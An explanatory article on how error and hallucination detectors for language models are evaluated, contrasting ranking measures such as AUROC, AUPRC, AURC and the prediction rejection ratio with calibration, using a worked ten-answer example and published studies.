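# Measuring error detectors for language models: ranking quality and calibration

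## What an error detector produces and how it is tested

An error detector is any method that assigns each of a language model's answers a single numerical score meant to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers publish these methods under several names, most often hallucination detection and uncertainty estimation. The score can come from the model's internal probabilities, from how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, or from the percentage confidence the model states when asked.

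A model's accuracy cannot replace a score for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. If the first model's errors get low scores, a user can catch them. If the second model's errors get the same scores as its right answers, the user has to check every answer or none.

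### How a test runs

A model answers a set of *n* questions, and a grader gives each answer a correctness label *y*, which is 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The detector gives each answer a score *s* without access to the labels. A measure then computes a single number from the *n* pairs (*s*, *y*). Because it uses only these pairs, the same few measures work for trivia, mathematics and programming.

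The grader can be very simple. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the usual checks as an exact match with the reference answer, a program that passes its unit tests, and a verified final result in mathematics. Free text takes more work to grade. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a common workflow in which a program measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, and a cut-off then turns that similarity into a label of right or wrong. Graders make mistakes, and a wrong label distorts the measured performance of both the detector and the model.

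The base rate is the share of tested answers that are right, which is the model's accuracy on the test set. It depends on the model and the questions, since the detector only scores the answers. It still affects how much a test can show, because a model that gets 95% of 400 questions right leaves only 20 errors to detect. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used some question sets that came with passages containing the answers. The models made too few mistakes to study when given these passages, so the researchers left them out.

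Each label applies to a single answer, and a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A score might therefore estimate either the chance that a particular answer is right or the chance that the model gets the question right on a fresh attempt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two and approximate the second by grading 100 answers to each question. Most tests use the label of a single answer, even when the score describes the question as a whole.

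### Where the scores come from

The score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are right, so many detectors use the geometric mean per token, which is about 0.71 here.

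Farquhar and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty over meanings instead of words. They have the model answer the same question ten times and group answers that imply each other. The score, semantic entropy, is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers (or, in the fuller version, of the probability). A high score indicates uncertainty. The score is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and about 0.80 when they split 7, 2 and 1.

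Sampling agreement is simpler and uses the same repeated answers. The confidence is the share of answers that agree with each other, so 7 matching answers out of 10 give 0.7. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the model must generate a full answer for each repeat.

One can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) contains a typical prompt for an integer from 0 (almost no chance of being correct) to 100 (total certainty). Dividing the reply by 100 gives a verbalized confidence.

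The last source is a classifier on hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a network computes before producing the next token. Researchers train it, often by plain logistic regression, on answers already labeled as right or wrong, and it outputs an estimated probability that a new answer is right. Yang and colleagues, who train such classifiers to predict success on a question, estimate that running one takes less computation than generating one token. Labeling the answers takes the most effort, and the labels may not help with other kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier performed worse when the new questions came from a different dataset.

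### Scores with and without a fixed scale

A confidence is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher for answers more likely to be right. Sampling agreement and classifier outputs are already in this form, and stated percentages are once divided by 100. The probability of an answer also lies between 0 and 1, but detectors commonly use its negative logarithm, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Semantic entropy has no fixed scale either. It can reach at most 2.30 with ten equally weighted samples and 4.61 with a hundred, while Huang and colleagues, who compute it from the probabilities of whole answers, report that it can exceed 100. Both negative log probability and semantic entropy are higher for more doubtful answers, but adding a minus sign reverses the order.

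The missing scale doesn't matter if the score is only used to rank answers, but it means the score can't be read as a probability. For example, it makes no sense to ask whether answers with an entropy of 0.80 are right 80% of the time.

Researchers who still want a confidence have to rescale the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) cap the highest 2% of these values across a test set, then rescale them all so that the capped answers get 0 and the most probable answer gets 1. The scores run from 0 to 1, as a confidence does, but a 1 means only that no other answer in that test set had a higher probability. The same answer could get a different score in another test set.

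Scores that lie between 0 and 1 from the start may be unreliable too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

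Repeated answers can agree when the model is wrong and disagree when it is right. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree perfectly but are all wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed on a question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. When a question has several right answers, the model alternates between them, and in an example from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) this alone lowers the confidence to 0.3. Only a comparison with labels can therefore show whether a score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability.

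### Two questions about the same scores

That comparison can measure ranking quality or calibration. Ranking quality, also called discrimination, is how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Calibration is how well the confidences hold as probabilities, so that 80% of all answers with confidence 0.8 are right. It is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. Halving every confidence, for example, leaves AUROC unchanged but can change the ECE.

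Whether ranking quality or calibration matters depends on how the score is used. Suppose a company's model drafts 1,000 replies a day and a reviewer has time for 50. The reviewer needs the 50 most doubtful replies, so only the order of the scores matters. An entropy works as well as a percentage, and it makes no difference if all the scores lie between 0.97 and 0.99.

A user who reads "80% likely right" next to a single answer has no list to compare it with, so the number itself has to be accurate, meaning that about 80% of the answers given that score should be right. Rules for deciding which answers to check also depend on accurate confidence. If letting an error through is ten times as bad as having to check an answer, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%, or equivalently when the confidence is below 0.9. If the scores only rank answers well, someone first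 has to use labelled answers to find the right cut-off.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call ranking less useful than calibration for deployment. That seems right for a percentage shown to a user, but too strong when scores are used to order a reviewer's queue. Published work emphasizes ranking. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found 146 that test scores against correctness. More than half of those, 81 papers, report only ranking measures, which show how well a detector sorts answers but not whether a score of 0.8 means a probability of 80%. Developers mostly report neither calibration nor anything close to it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

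### Ten answers and three detectors

A small invented test illustrates the two questions. A model answers ten questions and a grader marks six answers right, so the base rate is 0.6. Three detectors, A, B and C, score the same ten answers.

| Answer | Correctness label | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
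| 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Detector A gives every answer a different score, and none is below 0.91. This is a simplified version of the pattern Dai and Wang saw in stated percentages, which clustered near the top of the scale. Detector B gives every answer the same score, the model's overall accuracy. Detector C uses only two scores, as a method that sorts questions into easy and hard might.

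A reviewer with time to check only three answers would choose numbers 8, 9 and 10 if they used detector A. With detector C they could choose any three of the last five, and detector B would not help them choose. A user who treats the scores as probabilities would conclude from A that every answer is at least 91% likely to be right, from B that every answer is 60% likely to be right, and from C that half of the answers are 80% likely to be right and the rest 40%.

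## Ranking quality and the area under the ROC curve

A user can act on a detector's scores by choosing a threshold, accepting every answer that scores at or above it, and withholding the rest. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of correct answers that the user accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. "Positive" here means correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the user accepts.

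For detector A, whose ten scores run from 1.00 down to 0.91, the two rates rise as the threshold falls:

| Threshold | Accepted answers | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 1–4 | 4/6 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 1–5 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.95 | 1–6 | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.94 | 1–7 | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.93 | 1–8 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.91 | all | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each correct answer moves A's curve up by 1/6, and each wrong answer moves it to the right by 1/4. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up to the top left corner, then straight across to the top right.

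Answers with the same score are accepted or rejected together. Detector B gives all ten answers the same score, so the user can only accept all or none, and the curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Detector C gives four right answers and one wrong one the score 0.8, so its curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (1/4, 4/6). It then runs straight to (1, 1). A user could reach the points in between, on average, by picking at random among the tied answers.

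AUROC is the area under the curve. Each wrong answer adds a strip 1/4 wide under A's curve, and the four strips have heights 4/6, 5/6, 1 and 1. The area is (4/6 + 5/6 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

### The area as a count of pairs

The height of each strip is the share of right answers that score above one particular wrong answer. The average height is therefore the share of all right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. With *n*₁ right answers and *n*₀ wrong ones,

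AUROC = (1 / *n*₁*n*₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ) + ½ · 1(*s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ) ],

where *i* runs over the right answers, *j* runs over the wrong ones, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tie counts half, which matches the straight stretches of the curve.

The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. With A, the right answer scores higher in 21 of them. In the other three, answer 5 outscores answers 6 and 8, and answer 7 outscores answer 8. With B, all 24 pairs tie, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the value for a detector whose scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. With C, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and lower in 2, and the other 10 tie, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 17/24, or 0.708.

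C's upper group consists of A's top five answers, so C's AUROC is lower only because of ties. A ranks the correct answer higher in nine of the ten pairs that tie under C.

Some published formulas omit the tie term. *D²HScore* (2025), which proposes a hallucination detector, prints a formula that counts only strict wins. Applied literally, it would give B an AUROC of 0 and C an AUROC of 0.5. The omission matters a lot for stated percentages, which cluster on a few values, but has little effect on token probabilities because they rarely tie.

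### Changing the scale or the base rate

Applying a strictly increasing function *g* to the scores does not change AUROC. For any such function, *g*(*s*ᵢ) > *g*(*s*ⱼ) exactly when *s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ, and *g*(*s*ᵢ) = *g*(*s*ⱼ) exactly when *s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ, so every term in the double sum keeps its value.

For example, subtracting 0.9 from A's scores and multiplying the results by 10 spreads them from 0.1 to 1.0 and leaves AUROC at 0.875. Rounding can change AUROC because it can create ties. Rounding A's scores to the nearest whole number makes them all 1 and lowers AUROC to 0.5.

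Reversing a ranking changes its AUROC from *x* to 1 − *x*, so a value well below 0.5 means that the scores contain information but rank the answers in the wrong order. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers change in meaning when the question is reworded. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.761 on trivia questions but 0.334 on school mathematics problems. Flipping the score's sign would raise the mathematics AUROC to 0.666 but lower the trivia AUROC to 0.239. A user would need labelled answers to each kind of question to know which sign to use.

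AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because every pair contains one right answer and one wrong answer, however common each is. If the test contained ten copies of each wrong answer, the base rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.13. There would be 240 pairs instead of 24, and the right answer would score higher in 210 of them under A, so AUROC would still be 0.875. This holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Real test sets with different base rates usually contain different questions, and harder questions can change the scores of both right and wrong answers.

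### The area under the precision-recall curve

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area under the curve is called AUPRC. One common way to compute it is to average the precision at each right answer. For A, these precisions are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5/6 and 6/8, which average 0.931.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does depend on the base rate. If the test contains ten copies of each wrong answer, A's AUPRC falls to 0.761. B's precision equals the base rate at any threshold that accepts anything, so its AUPRC falls from 0.6 to 0.13. An AUPRC therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a useless detector on the same test.

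*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) covers models that answer questions about medical images. One detector, RadFlag, had an AUPRC of 73% on the answers of the model MedGemma-4B. But hallucinations were the positive class and made up 76.5% of those answers, so giving every answer the same score would have produced a slightly higher AUPRC of 76.5%. RadFlag's AUROC was 37%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

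The choice of positive class also matters for AUPRC. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses hallucinations as the positive class, with high scores for likely hallucinations. Swapping both the classes and the direction of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because the pairs are the same, but A's AUPRC drops from 0.931 to 0.854 when wrong answers become the positive class.

Many researchers recommend AUPRC when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is mistaken, and they derive a pair of formulas that show how the measures differ:

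AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) · E[FPR(*t*) / P(*s* > *t*)]

Here FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate at threshold *t*, P(*s* > *t*) is the share of all answers that score above *t*, and E is the average over thresholds set at the scores of the right answers. The two formulas differ only in the base rate and the division by P(*s* > *t*). That share is small at high thresholds, so wrong answers near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC the most.

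Detector A has two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, answers 5 and 6 and answers 7 and 8. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 1/24. Swapping the upper pair raises AUPRC from 0.931 to 0.958, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.948. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter most, whether or not one class is rare. If a user will accept only the few highest-scoring answers, AUPRC's extra weight on the top of the ranking makes sense.

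The extra weight can also favour one part of a mixed test set. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly made the small change to the ranking that most improved overall AUROC or AUPRC. Using AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while using AUPRC favoured the group with more positives and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the ranking in the other group worse. On four real datasets, the pattern was clearer where the groups' positive rates differed more and mixed where they were similar. A test that combines easy and hard questions could have the same problem, because right answers are more common among the easy ones.

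### Equal areas and different thresholds

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still perform differently at the threshold someone uses. Another detector might rank the ten answers, from the top, as three right, one wrong, three right and three wrong. The wrong answer in fourth place outscores three right ones, so AUROC is again 21/24, but this detector's ROC curve crosses A's. If the user can't tolerate any wrong answers, A lets through four right answers and the new detector only three. If one wrong answer is acceptable, A lets through five right answers and the new detector all six.

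In *Measuring classifier performance*, David Hand (2009) warns that when ROC curves cross, the detector with the larger area can be worse at almost every threshold people will use. Crossing is common because researchers mostly compare methods of similar quality. Hand cites an earlier comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a single method that was best at every threshold.

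For this reason, some researchers also report a single point on the curve. Recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1% or 5%, measures the share of right answers a user can keep while letting few wrong ones through. *D²HScore* instead reports the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. Which detector ranks higher can depend on the point chosen. A has the better recall at a false positive rate of 0, 67% against 50%, but the worse false positive rate at the threshold that first reaches 95% recall, 50% against 25%.

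Measuring a detector at very low false positive rates requires many wrong answers. With 40 wrong answers in a test, the false positive rate can only move in steps of 2.5%, so the test can't distinguish 1% from 2%. A compromise is to compute the area under only the low false positive part of the curve, which uses more of the data than a single point does.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that the threshold is well chosen. *REALIS* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, includes a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 that caught only 12% of the generated images, because it scored nearly all images, real and generated, below the fixed threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them, so the ranking may still be useful. Detector A has the opposite problem. A user who sets the threshold at 0.5 accepts all ten answers, including the four wrong ones.

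### Hand's objection about costs

Hand has a more fundamental objection to AUROC, about the loss from errors. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of *c*, withholding a right one incurs a loss of 1 − *c*, and correct decisions incur none. If the scores are true probabilities, accepting answers that score above *c* minimizes the expected loss. People who compare detectors often don't know *c*, so they might average each detector's lowest possible loss over many values of *c*. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average, but with values of *c* that come from the detector's own scores.

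Detectors B and C illustrate this well, since their scores match the share of right answers exactly in the ten-answer test. The lowest average cost per answer is:

| *c* | Cost of accepting a wrong answer, relative to withholding a right one | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 times | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 4 times | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Half of C's scores are 0.4 and half are 0.8, so its AUROC corresponds to the average cost in the first and last rows, 0.14. All of B's scores are 0.6, so its AUROC corresponds to the cost in the middle row, 0.24. Both satisfy Hand's relation, in which the average cost equals 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − AUROC). The two AUROCs are therefore based on different costs, although the cost of an error depends on how people use the answers, not on the detector. Hand likens this to measuring two people's heights with rulers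 whose units depend on the heights.

When the detectors are compared at the same value of *c*, C has a much lower loss than B at 0.6, but its loss is no lower at 0.4 or below, or at 0.8 or above. Someone who considers an accepted error ten times as bad as a withheld right answer should withhold every answer with either detector, so C's higher AUROC doesn't help them.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the cost over the same distribution of *c* for every detector. It rescales the result so that 0 means no separation between right and wrong answers and higher values mean larger savings. Researchers still have to choose the distribution. If they have no better information about costs, *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) recommends a default that depends on the base rate.

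In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) argue in reply to Hand that AUROC, read as the share of pairs ranked correctly, means the same thing for every detector. Hand's objection applies only when people treat a measure of ranking as a measure of decisions.

In their second reply, Flach and colleagues dispute the assumption that users always choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Many users don't know the ROC curve, and the best threshold on one set of answers may not be the best on the next. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen answer and, separately, draw *c* evenly between 0 and 1. Expected cost then falls linearly as AUROC rises, and *c* has the same distribution for every detector. This makes AUROC a consistent measure of decisions, but it assumes that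 the user ignores costs when choosing a threshold, and a user who knows the costs would do better.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) restate the objection without referring to costs. They show that AUROC also corresponds to the share of correct decisions averaged over thresholds, and that these thresholds still come from each detector's own scores. They accept AUROC as consistent when the user always selects a fixed share of cases, such as the 50 most doubtful of 1,000 replies. But if that share is known, measuring errors among those 50 replies is more informative than AUROC. If the share is unknown, using AUROC means treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they consider almost never realistic.

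Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later proposed choosing the measure according to how the user will set the threshold and what the user will then know about the harm from each kind of error. This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute for error detectors. AUROC is reasonable for comparing rankings before anyone has decided how to use them. Once a user knows the harm from each kind of error, or how many answers reviewers can check, detectors should be compared using a measure at that operating point.

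### How precise an AUROC is

An AUROC from a finite test is an estimate, and another sample of questions would give a different value. J. A. Hanley and B. J. McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error in the journal *Radiology* in 1982. With *A* for the AUROC, it is

SE² = [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*n*₁*n*₀),

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random right answers both outscore one wrong answer, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the chance that one right answer outscores two wrong ones. These terms are needed because the pairs share answers. A test with 120 right and 80 wrong answers has 9,600 pairs but far less information than 9,600 independent comparisons.

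For that test and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.031, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from 0.74 to 0.86. The base rate doesn't change the expected AUROC, but it does affect the precision of the estimate. If 180 of the 200 answers are right, the interval widens to 0.72–0.88 because only 20 answers are wrong. Halving the width takes about four times as many answers.

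The formula fails on very small tests. For detector A's ten answers, it gives an interval from 0.65 to 1.10, although AUROC can't exceed 1. Even the valid part of that interval includes detector C's AUROC of 0.708, so ten answers are far too few to establish that A ranks better than C.

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval for AUROC without the approximations behind the Hanley–McNeil formula. For a test of 200 answers, a researcher draws 200 of them at random, allowing repeats, computes AUROC, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) used this method on 200 human rights cases, in half of which the court had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.830 and an interval from 0.77 to 0.88. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives almost the same range. The calculation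 is the same for an error detector, with right and wrong answers in place of court decisions.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.851 on the same cases, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.90. The two models' intervals overlap, so they don't show which model ranks better. But checking for overlap isn't a proper test of the difference, because both models were tested on the same easy and hard cases. A better method is to compute both AUROCs on each resample and look at the spread of their difference.

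A confidence interval reflects only the variation that the researcher resamples. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question ten times and resampled those answers while keeping the questions fixed. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the AUROC of a single stated confidence was 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.076. On a set of 1,351 mathematics questions, the standard deviation was 0.010. These standard deviations measure chance variation in the models' replies, and a different selection of 60 problems would add more.

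A detector can have a high AUROC with a narrow confidence interval without having found signs of error. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to every AUROC above 0.85. The first is a bootstrap confidence interval from 1,000 resamples, whose lower limit must be at least 0.80. An AUROC of 0.85 on 200 answers, half right and half wrong, would narrowly fail, with a lower limit of about 0.796 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. The second check shuffles the labels to measure the AUROC the method gets by chance. The third compares the detector with a simple classifier that uses only the text of the answers. If the detector's AUROC isn't at least 0.05 higher, it may come from differences in wording between the right and wrong answers in the dataset. On two datasets, the text classifier did better than the detector under test.

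### Why recent benchmarks rely on AUROC

AUROC can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, because it depends only on how each detector ranks the answers. Li and colleagues use it as the primary measure for 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Their detectors range from stated confidences and entropies to classifiers on hidden states, and many of the scores would need rescaling before calibration could be measured. The endoscopy benchmark gives two other reasons for using AUROC: it needs no threshold, and it is less sensitive than AUPRC to how often a model hallucinates. *HalluScan* (2026) also uses AUROC as its primary measure, but includes ECE among its six measures.

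Del and colleagues make the most explicit argument for AUROC. They compared stated confidence with sampling agreement in three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 17 tasks. They decided against calibration measures because they don't trust the scale of either score. Models often state percentages that are consistently too high or too low, and the possible values of sampling agreement depend on the number of samples. With two samples, for example, the confidence is 1 if the answers agree and 0.5 if they don't. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers, which both scores might still do well.

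The argument works better for stated confidence than for sampling agreement. Stating percentages that are consistently too high doesn't affect AUROC, but a score with only two values produces many ties, as detector C shows. In Del and colleagues' mathematics tasks, sampling agreement had an average AUROC of 0.706 with two samples and 0.794 with eight. Some of that gain probably comes from fewer ties, since more samples allow more possible values. With two samples, averaging sampling agreement and stated confidence raised AUROC to 0.842, compared with 0.734 for stated confidence alone. Ties may help explain this gain too, because adding a stated percentage separates many answers that sampling agreement leaves tied.

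## Ranking measures for systems that can decline to answer

A system with an error detector can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a detector for short stretches of a model's text, gives a typical result. Human annotators judged 18.6% of the stretches to be wrong. Withholding the least certain 20% lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. These figures imply that about half of the withheld stretches were right.

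The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls. Detector A from the ten-answer example accepts answers in order from 1 to 10, and answers 5, 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. The best order would put all four wrong answers last.

| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted by A | Selective risk of A | Selective risk of the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
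| 50% | 1 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| 80% | 2 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| 90% | 3 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| 100% | 4 | 4/10 | 4/10 |

Declining more questions doesn't always lower selective risk. When A's coverage drops from 60% to 50%, the system withholds answer 6, which is correct, and the risk rises from 0.17 to 0.20.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. A's ten values average 0.164. The best possible order has an AURC of 0.113, because even a perfect detector must accept wrong answers once coverage exceeds the model's accuracy of 60%. A's excess AURC is the difference, 0.051. Detector B can only withhold answers at random, so its expected selective risk at every coverage, and therefore its AURC, is 0.4. Detector C, with ties broken at random, has an AURC of 0.271.

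Some researchers plot the accuracy of the accepted answers instead. The area under that curve (AUARC, or AURAC in some papers) equals 1 − AURC if both use the same coverages, so the two areas contain the same information. For A, AUARC is 0.836. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists AUARC as a measure of ranking and AURC as a measure of coverage. The two values add up to almost exactly 100% throughout the paper's results, so its overall ranking of methods, an average over seven measures, counts the same result twice.

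### The effect of the model's accuracy

AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the detector. A detector that assigns random scores has an expected AURC equal to the model's error rate. With such a detector, a model that is right 90% of the time would get about 0.10, which looks better than A's 0.164.

Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, without letting it write out its reasoning. Two detectors that measure agreement among repeated answers did little better than chance, one with an AUROC of 0.540 on school mathematics and the other with 0.546 on programming. Their AURCs were much further apart, at 0.972 and 0.396, because the model got nearly every mathematics problem wrong but more than half of the programming problems right.

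Subtracting the best possible AURC doesn't remove the effect of the model's accuracy. On a large test, the best possible AURC is approximately (1 − acc) + acc · ln(acc), where acc is the accuracy. Random scores have an excess AURC of 0.31 if the model is right 60% of the time, but 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time. Excess AURC is useful for comparing detectors on the same set of answers, but comparisons between models or datasets can be misleading.

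The area under the accuracy curve depends on both the accuracy of the answers and how well the scores rank them, so it is useful when a method changes both. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, let several language models vote on an answer and used their disagreement as the detector's score. They compared each of 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models with its best single member on each measure. Accuracy and AUROC each improved in 92% of the teams, while the area under the accuracy curve improved in all of them. Someone choosing between complete systems benefits from gains in both accuracy and ranking, but someone choosing a detector for an existing model needs to know which gains came from the detector.

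### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) puts the area on a scale where random scores get 0 and the best possible order gets 1:

PRR = (area for random scores − area for the detector) / (area for random scores − area for the best order).

With selective risk, A's PRR is (0.400 − 0.164)/(0.400 − 0.113) = 0.82. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which studies models that call external software, reports both PRR and a normalized AURC, for which lower is better. When both are computed from the same curve, the normalized AURC equals 1 − PRR, which is 0.18 for A.

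Other researchers use the same name for a different curve. They treat withheld answers as correct and plot the remaining errors as a share of the whole set. Random rejection then produces a sloping line instead of a flat one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes this line as falling steadily to zero. A's errors at the ten coverages average 0.13 of the whole set, compared with 0.22 for random scores and 0.10 for the best order, so the ratio is 0.75. With right-or-wrong labels, this version always equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

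*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses PRR as its main measure, on the grounds that normalization makes it robust to differences in the share of right answers. Strictly, this holds only for the whole-set version. If the test contained ten copies of each wrong answer, A's ratio on selective risk would fall from 0.82 to 0.77, while AUROC and the whole-set ratio would stay the same.

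The range of the curve matters even more. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) and *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) end the curve where the system has rejected half of the answers, since few users would reject more. On selective risk, this lowers A's ratio to 0.60, because it leaves out the top of the ranking, where A makes no mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses only the first 10% of the curve for one dataset and the first 30% for another, to match how often the models hallucinate. A would get a perfect 1 over the first 10% and 0.70 over the first 30%.

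AURC also depends on the range of coverage included. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier result, couldn't establish whether the original area covered the full curve or stopped at 73.7% coverage, so it reports both. The tested signal's advantage was smaller over the shorter range but did not reverse.

Ranking also requires a rule for ties. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied answers in the order they appear in the data. Under that rule, detector B's answers would stay in the order of the ten-answer table, and B would get the same 0.82 as A even though its scores contain no information. Averaging over random orders of the tied answers would correctly give B a value of 0.

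A paper that reports a rejection ratio should therefore state which curve it uses, how far the curve runs and how it treats ties. Unlike AUROC, the ratio also works when answers are partly right. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* uses it with quality scores for translations and summaries, and *Bayesian Evidence Fusion* with partial credit for computer tasks.

### Confident errors in AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. An error at the top of the ranking counts at every coverage, and at low coverage it is divided by a small number of accepted answers. If A's most confident answer were wrong, that error alone would add 0.293 to AURC, while an error in last place adds 0.010.

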